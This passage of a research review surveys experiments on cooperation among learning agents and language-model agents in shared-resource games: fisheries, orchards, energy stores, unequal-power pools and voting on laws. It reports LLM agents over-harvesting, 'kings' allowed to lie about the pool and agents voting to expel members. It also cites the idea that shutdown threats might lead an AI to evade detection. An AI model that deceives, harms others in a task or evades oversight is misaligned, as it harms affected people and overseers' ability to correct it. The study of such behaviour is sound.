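Yoshida and Man then made helping harder. In their second environment, food lies at one end of a row of five positions and the Partner is stuck at the other end, so the Possessor has to fetch the food, carry it across and hand it over. In the third, both agents roam a field and can feed each other. An agent whose energy falls too low cannot move, and accidents occasionally immobilise a healthy one. In both environments, agents learned to help when they were coupled, but not when they were uncoupled or could only observe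 the other's energy.

Seeing the other agent's condition did matter once an agent had a stake in it. Coupled Possessors that could not see the Partner's energy handed over food indiscriminately. In the food-sharing game, those that could see it passed food more often when the Partner needed it.

In a further test, the Possessor had to infer the Partner's energy from an "expression" of five numbers, which a fixed rule, the same for both agents, generated from energy. The Possessor learned to recover its own energy from its own expression, then applied this to the Partner. In the row environment, the pair survived for about 350 steps without coupling, 2,147 with coupling alone and more than 2,600 with coupling and observation. But coupled pairs also survived for between 1,125 and 1,628 steps when the Possessor's decoder was random and untrained. Yoshida and Man did not expect this and offer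 only a tentative explanation. The result suggests that reading the Partner accurately was useful in that environment but not essential.

All three environments also have something close to a shared consequence, because the episode ends for both agents if either one runs too low. Uncoupled agents still did not help, probably because an early ending deters an agent only if it would have earned more reward by continuing. Rewards for reducing a drive add up, apart from discounting, to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. A well-fed agent therefore has almost nothing more to earn and loses almost nothing when its partner's collapse cuts the episode short.

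Sanyal removed this complication by letting the actor's episode continue after its partner's death. He also replaced learning with a hand-built planner, so he could calculate exactly when the choice flips. In the one-step task, the actor has 0.55 energy and one item of food, and its partner has 0.20 energy. The actor eats the food if the coupling, the weight it gives its partner's shortfall relative to its own, is below about 0.91, and passes it to its partner if the coupling is higher. Eating leaves the actor at 0.79 and its partner at 0.19. At a coupling of 0.95, the actor passes the food, which leaves them at 0.54 and 0.44.

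A longer task required the actor to carry food along a corridor with a hazard in the middle. The coupled actor delivered the food at the ninth step. It finished with 0.605 energy instead of 0.745, and its partner finished with 0.27 instead of 0.02. When Sanyal cut the coupling, the actor stopped helping in both tasks. Feeding the coupling a wrong figure for the partner's energy had the same effect, but a sham intervention changed nothing. The tasks have no randomness, so reruns with 64 different seeds all gave the same results.

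Coupling did not guarantee a rescue. When living and moving used little energy, the corridor actor helped at every coupling from 0.25 upward. When they used a medium or large amount, no coupling up to 1 saved the partner, which suggests that an agent may bear another's loss in full and still be unable to prevent it.

Sanyal found that observation alone had no effect, but he cautions that this follows from the design of his planner, in which the partner's energy can affect the score only through the coupling. The finding leaves open whether observation could lead to helping in a richer system.

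### Fines and subsidies

A designer can also let agents fine one another for the harmful act. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, where imposing a fine also costs the agent that imposes it. Their simplest test is a public goods game in which five players can each contribute 1 to a fund that triples the money and divides it equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own contribution and so loses 0.4. If each of the other four players fines a non-contributor, contributing is the better choice when each fine is more than 0.1, because the fines then total more than 0.4. Trained agents needed larger fines. They all cooperated at fines of 0.3 or more, even when imposing a fine cost as much as 1.4. At 0.2, they all cooperated only if that cost was no more than 0.4.

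In a game of many steps, agents must recognise harm before they can fine another agent for it. Each agent trains a network to predict which of another agent's possible moves would most reduce the first agent's reward. The agent treats a move as defection if the network gives that move a higher probability than a random choice would, and the fine rises with that probability. The agent fines less often if earlier fines have not reduced the other's defections.

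Foraging, one of the test games, closely resembles the orchard. Twelve agents collect berries worth 3 points. Some can also take forbidden berries worth 4, but doing so permanently cuts the value of the ordinary berries to 1. With the adaptive fines, the agents learned to leave the forbidden berries alone and collected a total of 439. When an untrained network replaced the trained one, the total was 61. Fining every detected defection, without adapting to results, did about as well as the full method, because agents trained together soon had few defections to punish.

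D3C, a reward-sharing method in which agents learn how far to mix their rewards, performed well in the simpler games but did worse than ordinary selfish learners in the foraging game. Tang and colleagues do not explain why. Since D3C adjusts the mixture during training, the result does not show that a fixed exchange like that of Willis and colleagues would also fail.

The success of the fines depends on some generous assumptions. A formula makes agents punish and deducts the penalty for punishing from their own reward, which removes the temptation to leave punishment to others. Other methods in the comparison made punishment optional, and under most of them agents did not use it well. The reported totals also leave out the fines and the reward agents lose by imposing them. The network learns from the punisher's reward at the same step as the move, so in the orchard such a network would probably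 recognise a shot at its owner more easily than a shot at a tree not due to bear apples for another hundred steps.

Another approach is to pay an agent to avoid harm instead of fining it for causing harm. Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, studies a "principal" who suffers from an agent's pollution and can pay the agent to change course. The payment must at least cover what the agent expects to lose by switching from its own best action to the one the principal wants. If the agent expects 5 from the fast route and 3.5 from the clean route, the principal must pay at least 1.5. The principal doesn't know these values at first, so Helou's method searches for the smallest sufficient payment by making offers and tracking how often the agent accepts. Helou proves that, under certain assumptions about how the agent learns and explores, the average shortfall in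 total welfare shrinks towards zero over time.

Helou's simulation is much simpler than the theory. An agent moves along a line towards a goal and cares only about reaching it quickly. It can go fast and pollute heavily, go slowly and pollute moderately, or take a detour that removes pollution. Without payments, it mostly chose the fast action and pollution built up. Subsidising the detour at a flat rate made the agent take it more often early in each episode, which lowered pollution and raised total welfare. Helou presents these results only as charts. He concludes that incentive schemes are necessary, but comparing one subsidy with none shows only that a subsidy can work. The simulation also has only one polluter and one victim, so it doesn't test what happens with many victims, when each would prefer that another paid.

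### The cost of not knowing who did it

The table compares what each arrangement would need to make a shot unprofitable in the five-player orchard, first with a beam that spares the trees and then with one that kills a tree worth 10 apples.

| Arrangement | Beam spares trees | Beam kills a tree | What someone must observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward exchange | each keeps less than 0.25 | each keeps less than 0.75 | everyone's rewards |
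| Penalty for being ahead | β above 0.75 | β above 0.25 | everyone's rewards |
| Coupling to the victim | weight above 0.75 | weight above 0.17 | the victim's condition |
| Fine, or payment for holding fire | more than 3 | more than 1 | who fired |

Shared damage alone would have to exceed 15 apples to deter the shot. Its main advantage is that the tree's death reduces the shooter's harvest even if no one saw the shot, knows who fired or is willing to punish. The table also shows that damage too small to deter the shot by itself makes deterrence easier under every other arrangement.

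Despite this advantage, most of the loss falls on players who did not shoot. When a tree worth 10 apples dies, the shooter, the victim and the three bystanders lose 2 apples each. The shooter's expected loss would be the same if one of the five players, chosen at random, were fined 10 apples. Any method that identifies the shooter more reliably than a random draw would therefore deter more for the same total loss.

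The gap widens as the group grows. If an investigator identifies the shooter half the time and otherwise fines nobody, a fine of just over 6 deters the shot in a group of any size. Shared damage would have to exceed 15 apples to deter it with five players, 60 with twenty and 300 with a hundred. Reward exchange has a similar weakness, because each player must give up more of its reward in larger groups.

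Deterrence is imperfect because agents that learn by trial and error fire by accident while they explore, and some may keep firing anyway. Each of these shots destroys a tree for everyone. A fine paid to the victim only moves reward from one player to another, so the total stays the same. The fines in the experiments of Hughes and colleagues don't have this advantage, because nobody receives what the target loses.

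Another weakness of fines is that they reward concealment. *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Crable's article for the University of Southern California, says that threatening to shut down an AI system that violates moral principles might likewise only encourage it to evade detection. The article describes research on a different approach, which would give the machine something of its own to lose.

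### Does a machine need to be vulnerable?

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue in *Preventing antisocial robots* that preventing harm requires AI that is both "artificially vulnerable" and fully empathic. They say most work on artificial empathy teaches machines to recognise emotions or to perform suitable responses. They think this promotes sociopathic behaviour, because another's suffering has no effect on the machine itself. A human sociopath may also understand that someone is in pain without being restrained by it. The group includes the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and Kingson Man, who later ran the coupling experiments with Yoshida.

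In a 2019 paper, Man and Damasio outlined how to build vulnerability into a machine. As Crable describes it, the machine would treat certain internal variables as its "integrity" or "health" and try to keep them in balance. Harmful actions would upset the balance and good ones would restore it. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) summarises the expected benefit as a form of self-preservation like that of living things, which might lead to empathetic responses. Damasio told Crable that an empathic machine must behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

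The best reason to take this seriously is that designers cannot list every harmful act in advance, a point that Jonas Kaplan, another member of the group, makes to Crable about flexible AI systems. A stake in others' condition might restrain a machine in situations that no rule covers.

The coupling experiments seem to support the argument, since observing a partner's need had no effect until that need became the agent's own. But what they changed was an incentive. If one puts the coupled drive into the reward formula, the result is

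r = the Possessor's own reward + 0.5 · the reward the Partner would have earned.

This is reward sharing in one direction. The agent gives its own reward twice the weight of its partner's, the same ratio as in Clean Up at *s* = 0.25. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), an earlier version of the study, describes the coupling as a term in the individual's reward function. The agent does not need to feel distress to produce the result. Sanyal argues that his own coupling is more than a renamed social bonus, because the partner's shortfall enters the actor's internal state before the planner scores that state. Either way, the coupling works by changing which action scores best.

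The experiments also do not isolate the effect of vulnerability. Every Possessor had an energy level to protect, but the uncoupled ones let their Partners starve, so having something to lose was not enough to produce helping. Yoshida and Man define vulnerability more strongly, as a circular relation in which an agent in a bad state finds it harder to recover. Of their three environments, only the open field works that way, because an agent with too little energy cannot move. Coupled agents also helped in the other two, so helping did not require this stronger kind of vulnerability.

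The argument's claim of necessity is also hard to defend for games like these. Agents with no internal state to regulate spared the apples under reward exchange and left the forbidden berries alone under fines. Conversely, *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) points out that a Roomba robot vacuum already restores its own balance when it returns to its charger, but this gives it no reason to look after anyone else.

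Christov-Moore and colleagues could answer that in these tiny worlds the designer can measure every loss and put a number on it, while a robot in a hospital or on a street will cause harms that no reward formula records. This is a fair point, but coupling has the same problem, since the machine must detect the other's condition before that condition can affect it.

A vulnerable machine might also be more dangerous when its own supplies run low. In Gathering, agents attacked more when apples were scarce, and a machine with a "health" to protect could likewise have more reason to harm others. A coupled agent can reduce its share of a partner's distress either by helping or by blocking the signal that carries the distress. Neither Yoshida and Man's agents nor Sanyal's could block the signal, so they could reduce their share only by helping.

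## How do language-model agents treat a shared resource?

Most of the agents described so far learned from reward, often over thousands of episodes. A language-model agent instead chooses its moves by reading a description of the game, and in most studies the model is not trained during play. If the agent strips an orchard bare, it scores worse, but no training follows to make it pick less next time. The damage can change its behaviour only if it infers from the rules, the record of play or its own notes that taking less would serve its goal.

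A language-model agent can read in its first prompt that apples grow back slowly in a sparse patch, which a trained agent must learn by trial and error. But what the language-model agent will pursue is less certain, because its goal is a sentence in the prompt that it may follow loosely, and no discount factor fixes how much later rewards count. In nearly all the tests below, agents harm one another by taking too much, like Hardin's herdsman, rather than by attacking.

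### The GovSim fishery

The best-known test is GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five agents share a resource for up to 12 months. In the fishery version, a lake holds at most 100 tons of fish, and each month runs as follows:

1. Each agent privately decides how many tons to catch.
2. The agents learn what everyone caught and discuss it in ordinary language.
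3. Each agent reflects on the month and stores what it wants to remember.
4. The remaining fish double in number, up to the limit of 100 tons.

If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses and nobody can catch any more fish. The pasture and pollution versions use the same arithmetic. In the pasture version, shepherds decide how many flocks to graze on common land. In the pollution version, factory owners decide how much to produce, and each unit pollutes a shared river.

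With a full lake, the agents can take 10 tons each and leave 50, which double back to 100. Suppose everyone takes a tenth of the stock each month, except that one agent takes an extra ton in the first month. The second month then starts with 98 tons, and the stock stays there if everyone goes back to taking a tenth. The agent that overfished gains 1 ton in the first month but loses 0.2 tons in each of the remaining 11, or 2.2 tons in total. So an agent gains from overfishing only when fewer than five months remain, or when it expects the others to empty the lake anyway.

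Most 2024 models emptied the lake. Even the best model's survival rate, the share of runs that lasted all 12 months, was below 54%. Piatti and colleagues attributed most failures to the agents' inability to work out how their catches would affect the group in the long run. To test a remedy, they added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink next month if everyone caught more than a stated amount. Asking what would happen if everyone did the same is a kind of moral reasoning called *universalisation*. With the added sentence, groups survived about four months longer on average. But the sentence also told agents how much they could safely catch, so they may have done better partly because they no longer had to calculate it.

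Those results are weak evidence about current models. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), the closest recent repeat, kept the five agents, the 12 rounds and the doubling fish. In 72.5% of the 40 runs of its basic version, the fishery lasted to the end with at least one agent still active. That figure averages eight models, including small ones such as GPT-5.4 Nano, whereas the best model of 2024 reached at most 54%. Unlike in the earlier game, Rehm's agents must each obtain seven units a round or draw on savings, and an agent that runs out of savings leaves the game. Five agents that catch exactly seven units each take 35 in total, well under the safe limit of 50, so the rule may steer them towards a sustainable catch.

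### An orchard that no team preserved

If agents overuse a resource because they don't understand how it regrows, explaining the regrowth should help. The orchard game in OpenSocialJax, the benchmark with hidden rules, gives some evidence on this. Guo and colleagues hid the payoffs and some details of regrowth, but they explained in the prompt that regrowth depends on nearby apples and warned that a patch eaten bare produces nothing for the rest of the trial.

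Eight models played in teams of five copies: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.5-4B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and GLM-5.3-Flash. Each team played five trials under each of three sets of rules, for 120 trials in all. Every team ate its last apple before the trial ended. That alone shows little, because the agents knew that a trial lasted at most 400 steps, and stripping the trees just before the end harms nobody. But the GPT and open-source teams stripped the orchard early in every trial and did no better with experience.

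Only the Claude Opus 5.5 team kept the orchard productive for much longer. Its agents, all copies of the same model, worked out that they should wait for apples to regrow, and one wrote itself a rule never to take the last three apples in a patch. The orchard lasted longest in the second trial. From the third trial on, almost all the agents noted that holding back did not benefit them because others stripped the patches anyway.

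Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 13.5 points per agent and GPT-6-Sol 10.2. The other six models scored between 8.3 and 9.3, close to a scripted player that eats apples as fast as it can. About half of Claude's lead over GPT-6-Sol came from picking apples at the right time rather than from sparing the orchard. Claude ate 72% of its apples at the stage that paid most, against 52% for GPT-6-Sol, although both knew roughly the same share of the payoffs. Dividing each score by the points earned per apple gives roughly 16 apples for a Claude agent and 14 for a GPT-6-Sol agent.

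Guo and colleagues then put five different models in one orchard. Claude's agent soon stopped leaving apples to regrow, and its score fell to the level of the others. It noted that "apples held back mostly go to others." The agents could fire a beam that sent a rival back to a starting point and froze it for 12 steps. One of Claude's agents recorded that hitting the worst offender once or twice had not stopped that agent. The beam did not affect the apples, so the game does not test whether agents avoid an attack that harms the resource.

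The benchmark's river game turned out differently. Guo and colleagues used the formula 1/Σsᵢ², where sᵢ is agent *i*'s share of the work, to measure how widely each team shared the cleaning. If five agents clean equally, the result is 5. If one does 60% and the rest do 10% each, it is 2.5. This number fell from trial to trial for nearly every model. A fall can mean that some agents are free-riding or that the team has divided its labour sensibly, so the researchers also looked at total cleaning. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 kept both cleaning and rewards high, which suggests a division of labour. GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned and earned less in later trials, which suggests free-riding.

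In the mixed team, DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped cleaning. Claude's agent noticed that one of its partners never cleaned, but kept cleaning anyway. The team picked more apples than any single-model team except Claude's own, though Claude's agent earned far less than it had in a team of its copies. The result probably differs from the orchard's because other agents can eat the apples one agent spares, but picking the apples that grow after an agent cleans doesn't undo the cleaning. With only three sets of rules per game, smaller differences between models could easily be due to chance.

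### Self-interest or short-sightedness?

A group may ruin a shared resource because each member ignores others' losses, or because each gives too little weight to its own later losses. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) designed a test that helps separate these explanations. Four copies of a model act as households that share a store of electricity. Each household has a surplus of 7.25 kWh by day and needs 10 kWh at night, so it falls 2.75 kWh short, or 11 kWh across all four. The households can draw the difference from the store, switch off some appliances or, if the store runs out, buy from the grid.

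The store holds 60 kWh when in good condition and starts half full. It replenishes itself by

r · S · (1 − S/60),

where *S* is the energy in it and *r* sets the speed. Replenishment is greatest when the store is half full and drops to zero when it is empty. The researchers changed only *r*, so that the greatest replenishment was above, equal to or below the 11 kWh that the households lacked.

Each agent's goal was to keep its own electricity running. The prompt included a warning that drawing heavily on the store could reduce later capacity for everyone, but no instruction to cooperate. Agents could not communicate or see what the others had taken. The table shows the *reserve gap*, the average fraction by which the store fell below the half-full level, over ten runs of 24 rounds. The last two rows are for players whose moves were calculated to serve only their own interests, at two discount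 factors.

| | Peak 13.75 kWh | Peak 11.00 kWh | Peak 10.00 kWh | Peak 9.17 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| Selfish players, discount factor 0.95 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Selfish players, discount factor 0.90 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.356 | 0.582 |

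All three models preserved the store as long as replenishment could meet demand, so the prompt by itself did not cause depletion. When replenishment fell short, all three drained it. In the scarcest condition, the store became practically empty in 29 of the 30 runs, usually between rounds 14 and 20. Yet the shortage was only 1.83 kWh a night. If we ignore wear on the store, the households could have closed it by each switching off about 0.46 kWh, less than 5% of their night-time demand. Instead, in the first 12 rounds, the groups requested between 1.04 and 1.48 times the maximum replenishment. They bought more than 93% of their grid electricity in the last 12.

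The researchers compared this behaviour with two calculations. In the first, a "social planner" chooses one policy for all four households to serve the whole group. In the second, called *open access*, each household does the best it can for itself, given what the others do. At a discount factor of 0.95, where a loss twelve rounds away counts for 54% of its full value, households preserved the store under both calculations in every condition. At 0.90, where the same loss counts for 28%, households under open access drained the store much as the models did, and Grok-4.3's behaviour came very close to that calculation. Households acting only for themselves could therefore keep the store healthy if they gave later losses enough weight.

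The comparison describes the outcome but does not explain how the models reached it. The models were never given a discount factor, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that limited planning, a poor grasp of replenishment or a failure to coordinate could each have produced the same curve. The calculations are also approximate, because they allow only policies that contribute, save and request fixed fractions, and they assume that play goes on forever. The actual runs stopped after 24 rounds, and the agents did not know in advance when they would end. The tests used small or mid-sized models, so they do not show whether a stronger one would do better.

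### Selfish instructions and large groups

In the electricity test, every agent had a private goal. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) varied the goal and group size in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write a strategy in words, under either a "selfish" or a "collective" instruction, then turn it into a program. The programs played for 20 rounds without further calls to the model, which made groups of up to 256 feasible.

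In their common-pool game, the stock starts at 4 units per player. A restrained player takes an equal share of half the stock, and an intensive player takes twice as much. If everyone shows restraint, the stock regrows completely. If everyone takes the larger amount, it disappears for good in one round. A player who takes the larger amount once, at full stock, while everyone else stays restrained gains 2 units. By the game's regrowth formula, that player later loses about 0.7 units in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. The player has a reason to take more in both groups, but bears almost none of the damage in the larger one.

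The researchers scored each group on a scale from the worst possible total to the best. With four players, Gemini's programs did well whatever the mix of instructions. With 64 players, even a group of only Gemini's collective programs scored just 50%. Claude's and GPT's collective programs scored highly at every group size, so a large group can still do well. When most of the programs were selfish, however, these two models' groups scored worse as they grew.

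In a simulation, 512 users then chose a model and an instruction, and could copy others who earned more. When the programs met in groups of four, 56% of users ended up using the collective instruction, and the groups scored 91% of the scale. In groups of 64, only 19% did, and the groups scored 15%. The researchers supplied the selfish instruction, so this result is about what competition between users would favour, not what models do by default. The programs also had only two possible actions, and the models had little time to reason when writing the programs.

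### Cooperation that ignores the stakes

A group may preserve its resource for reasons that have little to do with the threatened damage. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a *collective-risk dilemma*. This game has no stock to harvest, so its results aren't directly comparable with those of the fishery or the electricity store. Six players each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund falls short of 120 units, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability *p*.

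With an equal split, each player contributes 20 and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps an average of 36 when *p* is 0.1, but 4 when it is 0.9. Contributing is therefore wasteful for the group at low risk and worthwhile at high risk. At zero risk, it lowers the contributor's return and helps no one.

Four of the five models paid about 20 at every positive level of risk, and four of the five also paid when there was no risk. The first row of the table shows the average payment with no risk. The other rows come from games in which the researchers used neutral wording and told each agent that only its own final cash mattered.

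| Condition | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3-235B | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk, standard prompt | 20.9 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 18.0 | 37.4 |
| No risk, own cash only | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 36.7 |
| 10% risk, own cash only | 19.8 | 20.2 | 7.7 | 6.4 | 36.7 |
| 90% risk, own cash only | 20.2 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 10.1 | 38.7 |

Neutral wording alone changed little, but stating the goal eliminated most payments at zero risk. Even with the goal stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from paying a small amount at low risk to paying the full share at high risk. Strong dislike of risk could explain why Claude and Gemini paid at 10% risk, but not why they paid at zero risk under the standard prompt. In separate calls, Huynh and colleagues asked the models whether paying 2 every round or paying nothing would earn more. Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly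 and changed their answers with the risk, but their payments hardly changed. In the original experiment with people, which used the same rules, half of the groups reached the target at 90% risk and none did at 10%.

Groups whose players pay only an equal share also fail easily when one player pays less. Qwen3-235B usually paid 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so its groups almost always fell short of the target by the amount withheld in the last round. Groups of six Gemini agents always met the target, but when one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because the other five players paid exactly their share and left no margin. Claude's groups paid slightly more than necessary, so they could make up for the shortfall.

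These results suggest that a lake in the fishery tests may survive because the agents divide a round number equally, whatever the danger. To find out, a researcher has to vary how much damage overuse does and see whether the catch changes, much as Huynh and colleagues varied the risk.

### One agent that can take everything

The games so far gave every agent the same powers. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gave agents unequal powers, following an experiment that Cox, Ostrom and Walker ran with people. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for 12 rounds. What they leave doubles each round, up to $120, and the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. An agent earns 1 point for every $3 it takes, plus a quarter of a point for every dollar left in the pool.

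An agent that takes another $3 gains 1 point, but each of the four agents, including the taker, loses 0.75. The taker ends up 0.25 ahead, while the group loses 2 overall. In the orchard's notation, *g* is 1, *D* is 3 and *n* is 4. The agents would earn most by taking nothing, but they can sustain the pool while taking up to $60 in total.

Borah compared four versions of the game. In the first, all agents choose at once and may take up to $30 each. In the second, a "boss" has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. In the third, a "king" also chooses last and may take everything that is left. In the fourth, the king also announces the size of the pool to the others and may lie about it. The table gives the percentage of five runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

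| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most kings played badly even by selfish standards. If the other three players take $15 each and leave $75, a king that takes it all earns 25 points and ends the game. A king that takes only $15 earns 20 points, plus another 20 in every later round if the others keep doing the same. Seizing the pool is therefore a selfish player's best move only in the last round. The kings in the surviving GPT-4o and o3 runs played roughly this way, taking little for most of the game and a large share at the end. GPT-4o-mini's king took 96% of what was left on average, and its pool never outlasted the first round.

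The poor results don't seem to come from misunderstanding the rules. In a separate quiz, GPT-4o-mini named a sustainable amount to take in all 50 questions. Across eleven models, the pool collapsed sooner when the boss or king took a larger share (correlation −0.86). The game's rules partly explain this, since one agent with no limit can empty the pool whatever the others do.

The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025. Gemini-3.1-Flash, one of five other models that Borah tested, preserved the pool in every run with an honest king, so not all newer models fail. A higher score on Borah's efficiency measure does not always mean more points, because the measure rewards taking as much as the pool can sustain. Under equal power, GPT-5 had a perfect efficiency score of 1.0 and earned 925 points, while GPT-4o scored 0.81 but earned 1,052 points by leaving more in the pool.

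### Laws that would have saved the group

Ostrom replied to Hardin that users can save a commons by making rules. Rehm let language-model agents make them. After each round of fishing, the agents discuss the state of the lake and may propose a law as a short computer program. A law can limit catches, impose fines, move money between accounts or expel a member. The software tests each proposal on a copy of the game, shows voters its immediate effects, and enforces it from then on if a majority approves.

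He ran three versions with Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, two Qwen 3.5 models and two Mistral models, five runs each. In the easy version, the full lake yields 50 units a round and the five agents need 35. In the hardest, the yield falls to 28, enough for exactly four agents. The agents can then survive only by living off savings, sharing money or reducing their number.

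When fish were abundant, no one starved during the 12 rounds in 52.5% of runs where agents could not make laws and 75.0% of runs where they could. The difference is no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Under the worst scarcity, lawmaking barely helped, raising the share of runs without starvation from zero to 2.5%.

Of the agents' 2,171 proposals across the three versions, 16.9% would have expelled a member whom the preview named, which could have rescued the group. Voters passed only 1.6% of these, compared with 35.4% of limits on catches. The vote was not the only obstacle, because when Rehm let one agent enact laws without a vote, every expulsion passed but survival under the worst scarcity reached only 15%. Timing may also have mattered. All seven runs that first expelled a member within the first three rounds avoided starvation, compared with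 one of the six that waited until late in the game, though the groups that acted early may have been healthier to begin with.

The way a law was presented on the ballot strongly affected the vote. Rehm took one expulsion law from a run and had all eight models vote on versions of it. They approved it in 8% of cases when it took effect at once and the preview named the victim, and in 55% when it would expel someone only in a later crisis. The difference remained when voters saw the full program, although most then described the expulsion in their own words. Agents' approval of their own expulsion also varied widely, from 2.5% to 91% of cases, depending on a single added sentence of framing.

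It is debatable whether a vote against expulsion is a failure. Rehm's main measure counts a run as a success if nobody starves, even if the group expelled a member to prevent starvation. Expulsion resembles the removal beam in Commons Harvest, because both harm one player and reduce demand on the resource. The agents almost stopped proposing expulsions when they started with a shared fund of 100 units, which they had to pass laws to spend. With the fund, 11 of 40 runs got through the worst scarcity without starvation, ten of them with all five members still present.

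### Do models trained to reason defect more?

Two studies from 2025 raised the concern that reasoning might make agents less cooperative. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had models play a public goods game in which they could join a group that punishes free-riders. Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 series, struggled to cooperate, while some conventional models kept cooperation high. According to Borah's summary, the reasoning models avoided the cost of punishing others and contributed less, which lowered their own payoffs as well as the group's.

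In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann and colleagues built MoralSim, which places models in a Prisoner's Dilemma or a public goods game where the profitable move conflicts with a moral norm. No model acted morally throughout, and behaviour varied with the game, the framing, the opponent and the threat to the agent's survival, so it is risky to rank models as cooperative or selfish from a single game. Both studies compare models that differ in much besides their training to reason.

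Later comparisons of models with and without reasoning have mixed results. In Borah's game with equal power, o4-mini was the only one of the six models in the table that ever lost the pool, which fits the worry about reasoning models. But o3, another reasoning model, never lost it, and with a king in charge the conventional GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B failed as completely as o4-mini. Borah also counts GPT-5 among the models without reasoning, although OpenAI built reasoning into it, so averages for the two groups would mean little. In the OpenSocialJax orchard, GPT-6-Luna with reasoning on and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with reasoning off both averaged 8.9 points.

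A cleaner method is to vary how much the same model reasons, which separates the effect of reasoning at the time of the decision from the effect of training. In the scarcest version of the electricity game, greater reasoning effort greatly reduced Gemini-3.1-flash-lite's overuse, cutting its reserve gap from 0.455 to 0.102. GPT-5.4-mini's gap rose from 0.394 to 0.463 and Grok-4.3's from 0.576 to 0.581, but these changes are small enough to be due to chance.

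Rehm found a larger benefit from extended reasoning across his eight models. Under the worst scarcity, it raised the share of runs without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5% (11 of 40). Agents that reasoned longer proposed and passed more expulsions, and all 11 successful groups had reduced their membership. Resources also became less equally distributed, with the Gini coefficient rising from 0.087 to 0.174. In a public goods game, an agent that stops contributing to the group would be scored as a defector, but in this fishery a similar readiness to let someone go without food kept the remaining members fed.

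## What does defection in such a game show about the agent?

An agent that strips a patch of apples may be doing what serves it best, or it may not have worked out that the apples won't grow back. The patch ends up bare either way. To learn something about the agent, an experimenter has to change the game in ways that would affect behaviour differently depending on the cause. At least five causes are possible:

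- Harm still pays. The agent takes full account of its own later loss, and its gain is larger.
- The agent cannot foresee the damage, or cannot trace a later loss to its own act.
- The agent expects others to defect, so sparing the resource looks pointless.
- The agent cannot carry out the cooperative policy. It might gain by cleaning the river, for example, but be unable to aim the cleaning beam.
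- The wording of the task drives the agent's choice, whatever the payoffs are.

### Five changes to the game

The table gives the expected effect of five changes on defection, for an agent with only one of these causes at work.

| Cause | Agent bears more of the damage | Agent plays alone | Damage is immediate | Agent is told the consequence | Story is reworded, same payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
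| Harm still pays | stops once the loss exceeds the gain | stops | stops only if the delay made harm pay | no change | no change |
| Cannot foresee or trace the damage | little change | may continue, but the damage is easier to trace | falls | falls | no change |
| Expects others to defect | little change if the resource seems lost anyway | stops | little change | little change, unless also told what others will do | changes only if the story alters the expectation |
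| Cannot carry out the cooperative policy | no change | continues, unless the difficulty was coordination | no change | no change | no change |
| Wording drives the choice | no change | no change if the story stays the same | no change | may fall even if the warning is false | changes |

Comparing an agent's behavior at different shares of damage is informative only if the share rises enough to make shooting a net loss for the shooter. In the five-player orchard, shooting benefits the shooter until it bears 30% of the damage, so an increase from 20% to 25% should have no effect even on an agent that calculates perfectly. Having the agent play alone is a useful test for overpicking but not for attacks, because there is nobody to shoot. To test attacks, an experimenter could instead add scripted rivals that never fire, which would give the agent no reason to expect an attack.

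Inability is hard to identify from the table because almost nothing changes. A more direct test is to supply the missing skill, for instance by having the software aim the beam, and see whether the agent then cleans the river.

An agent can also defect out of both ignorance and selfishness, which makes each cause harder to detect. Suppose a selfish agent in the five-player orchard doesn't know that its beam kills trees. If the experimenter tells it, it will keep shooting because it still comes out 1 apple ahead. Because its behavior doesn't change, the experimenter may wrongly conclude that ignorance played no part. To get the agent to stop, the experimenter would have to tell it about the damage and raise its share of that damage in the same run.

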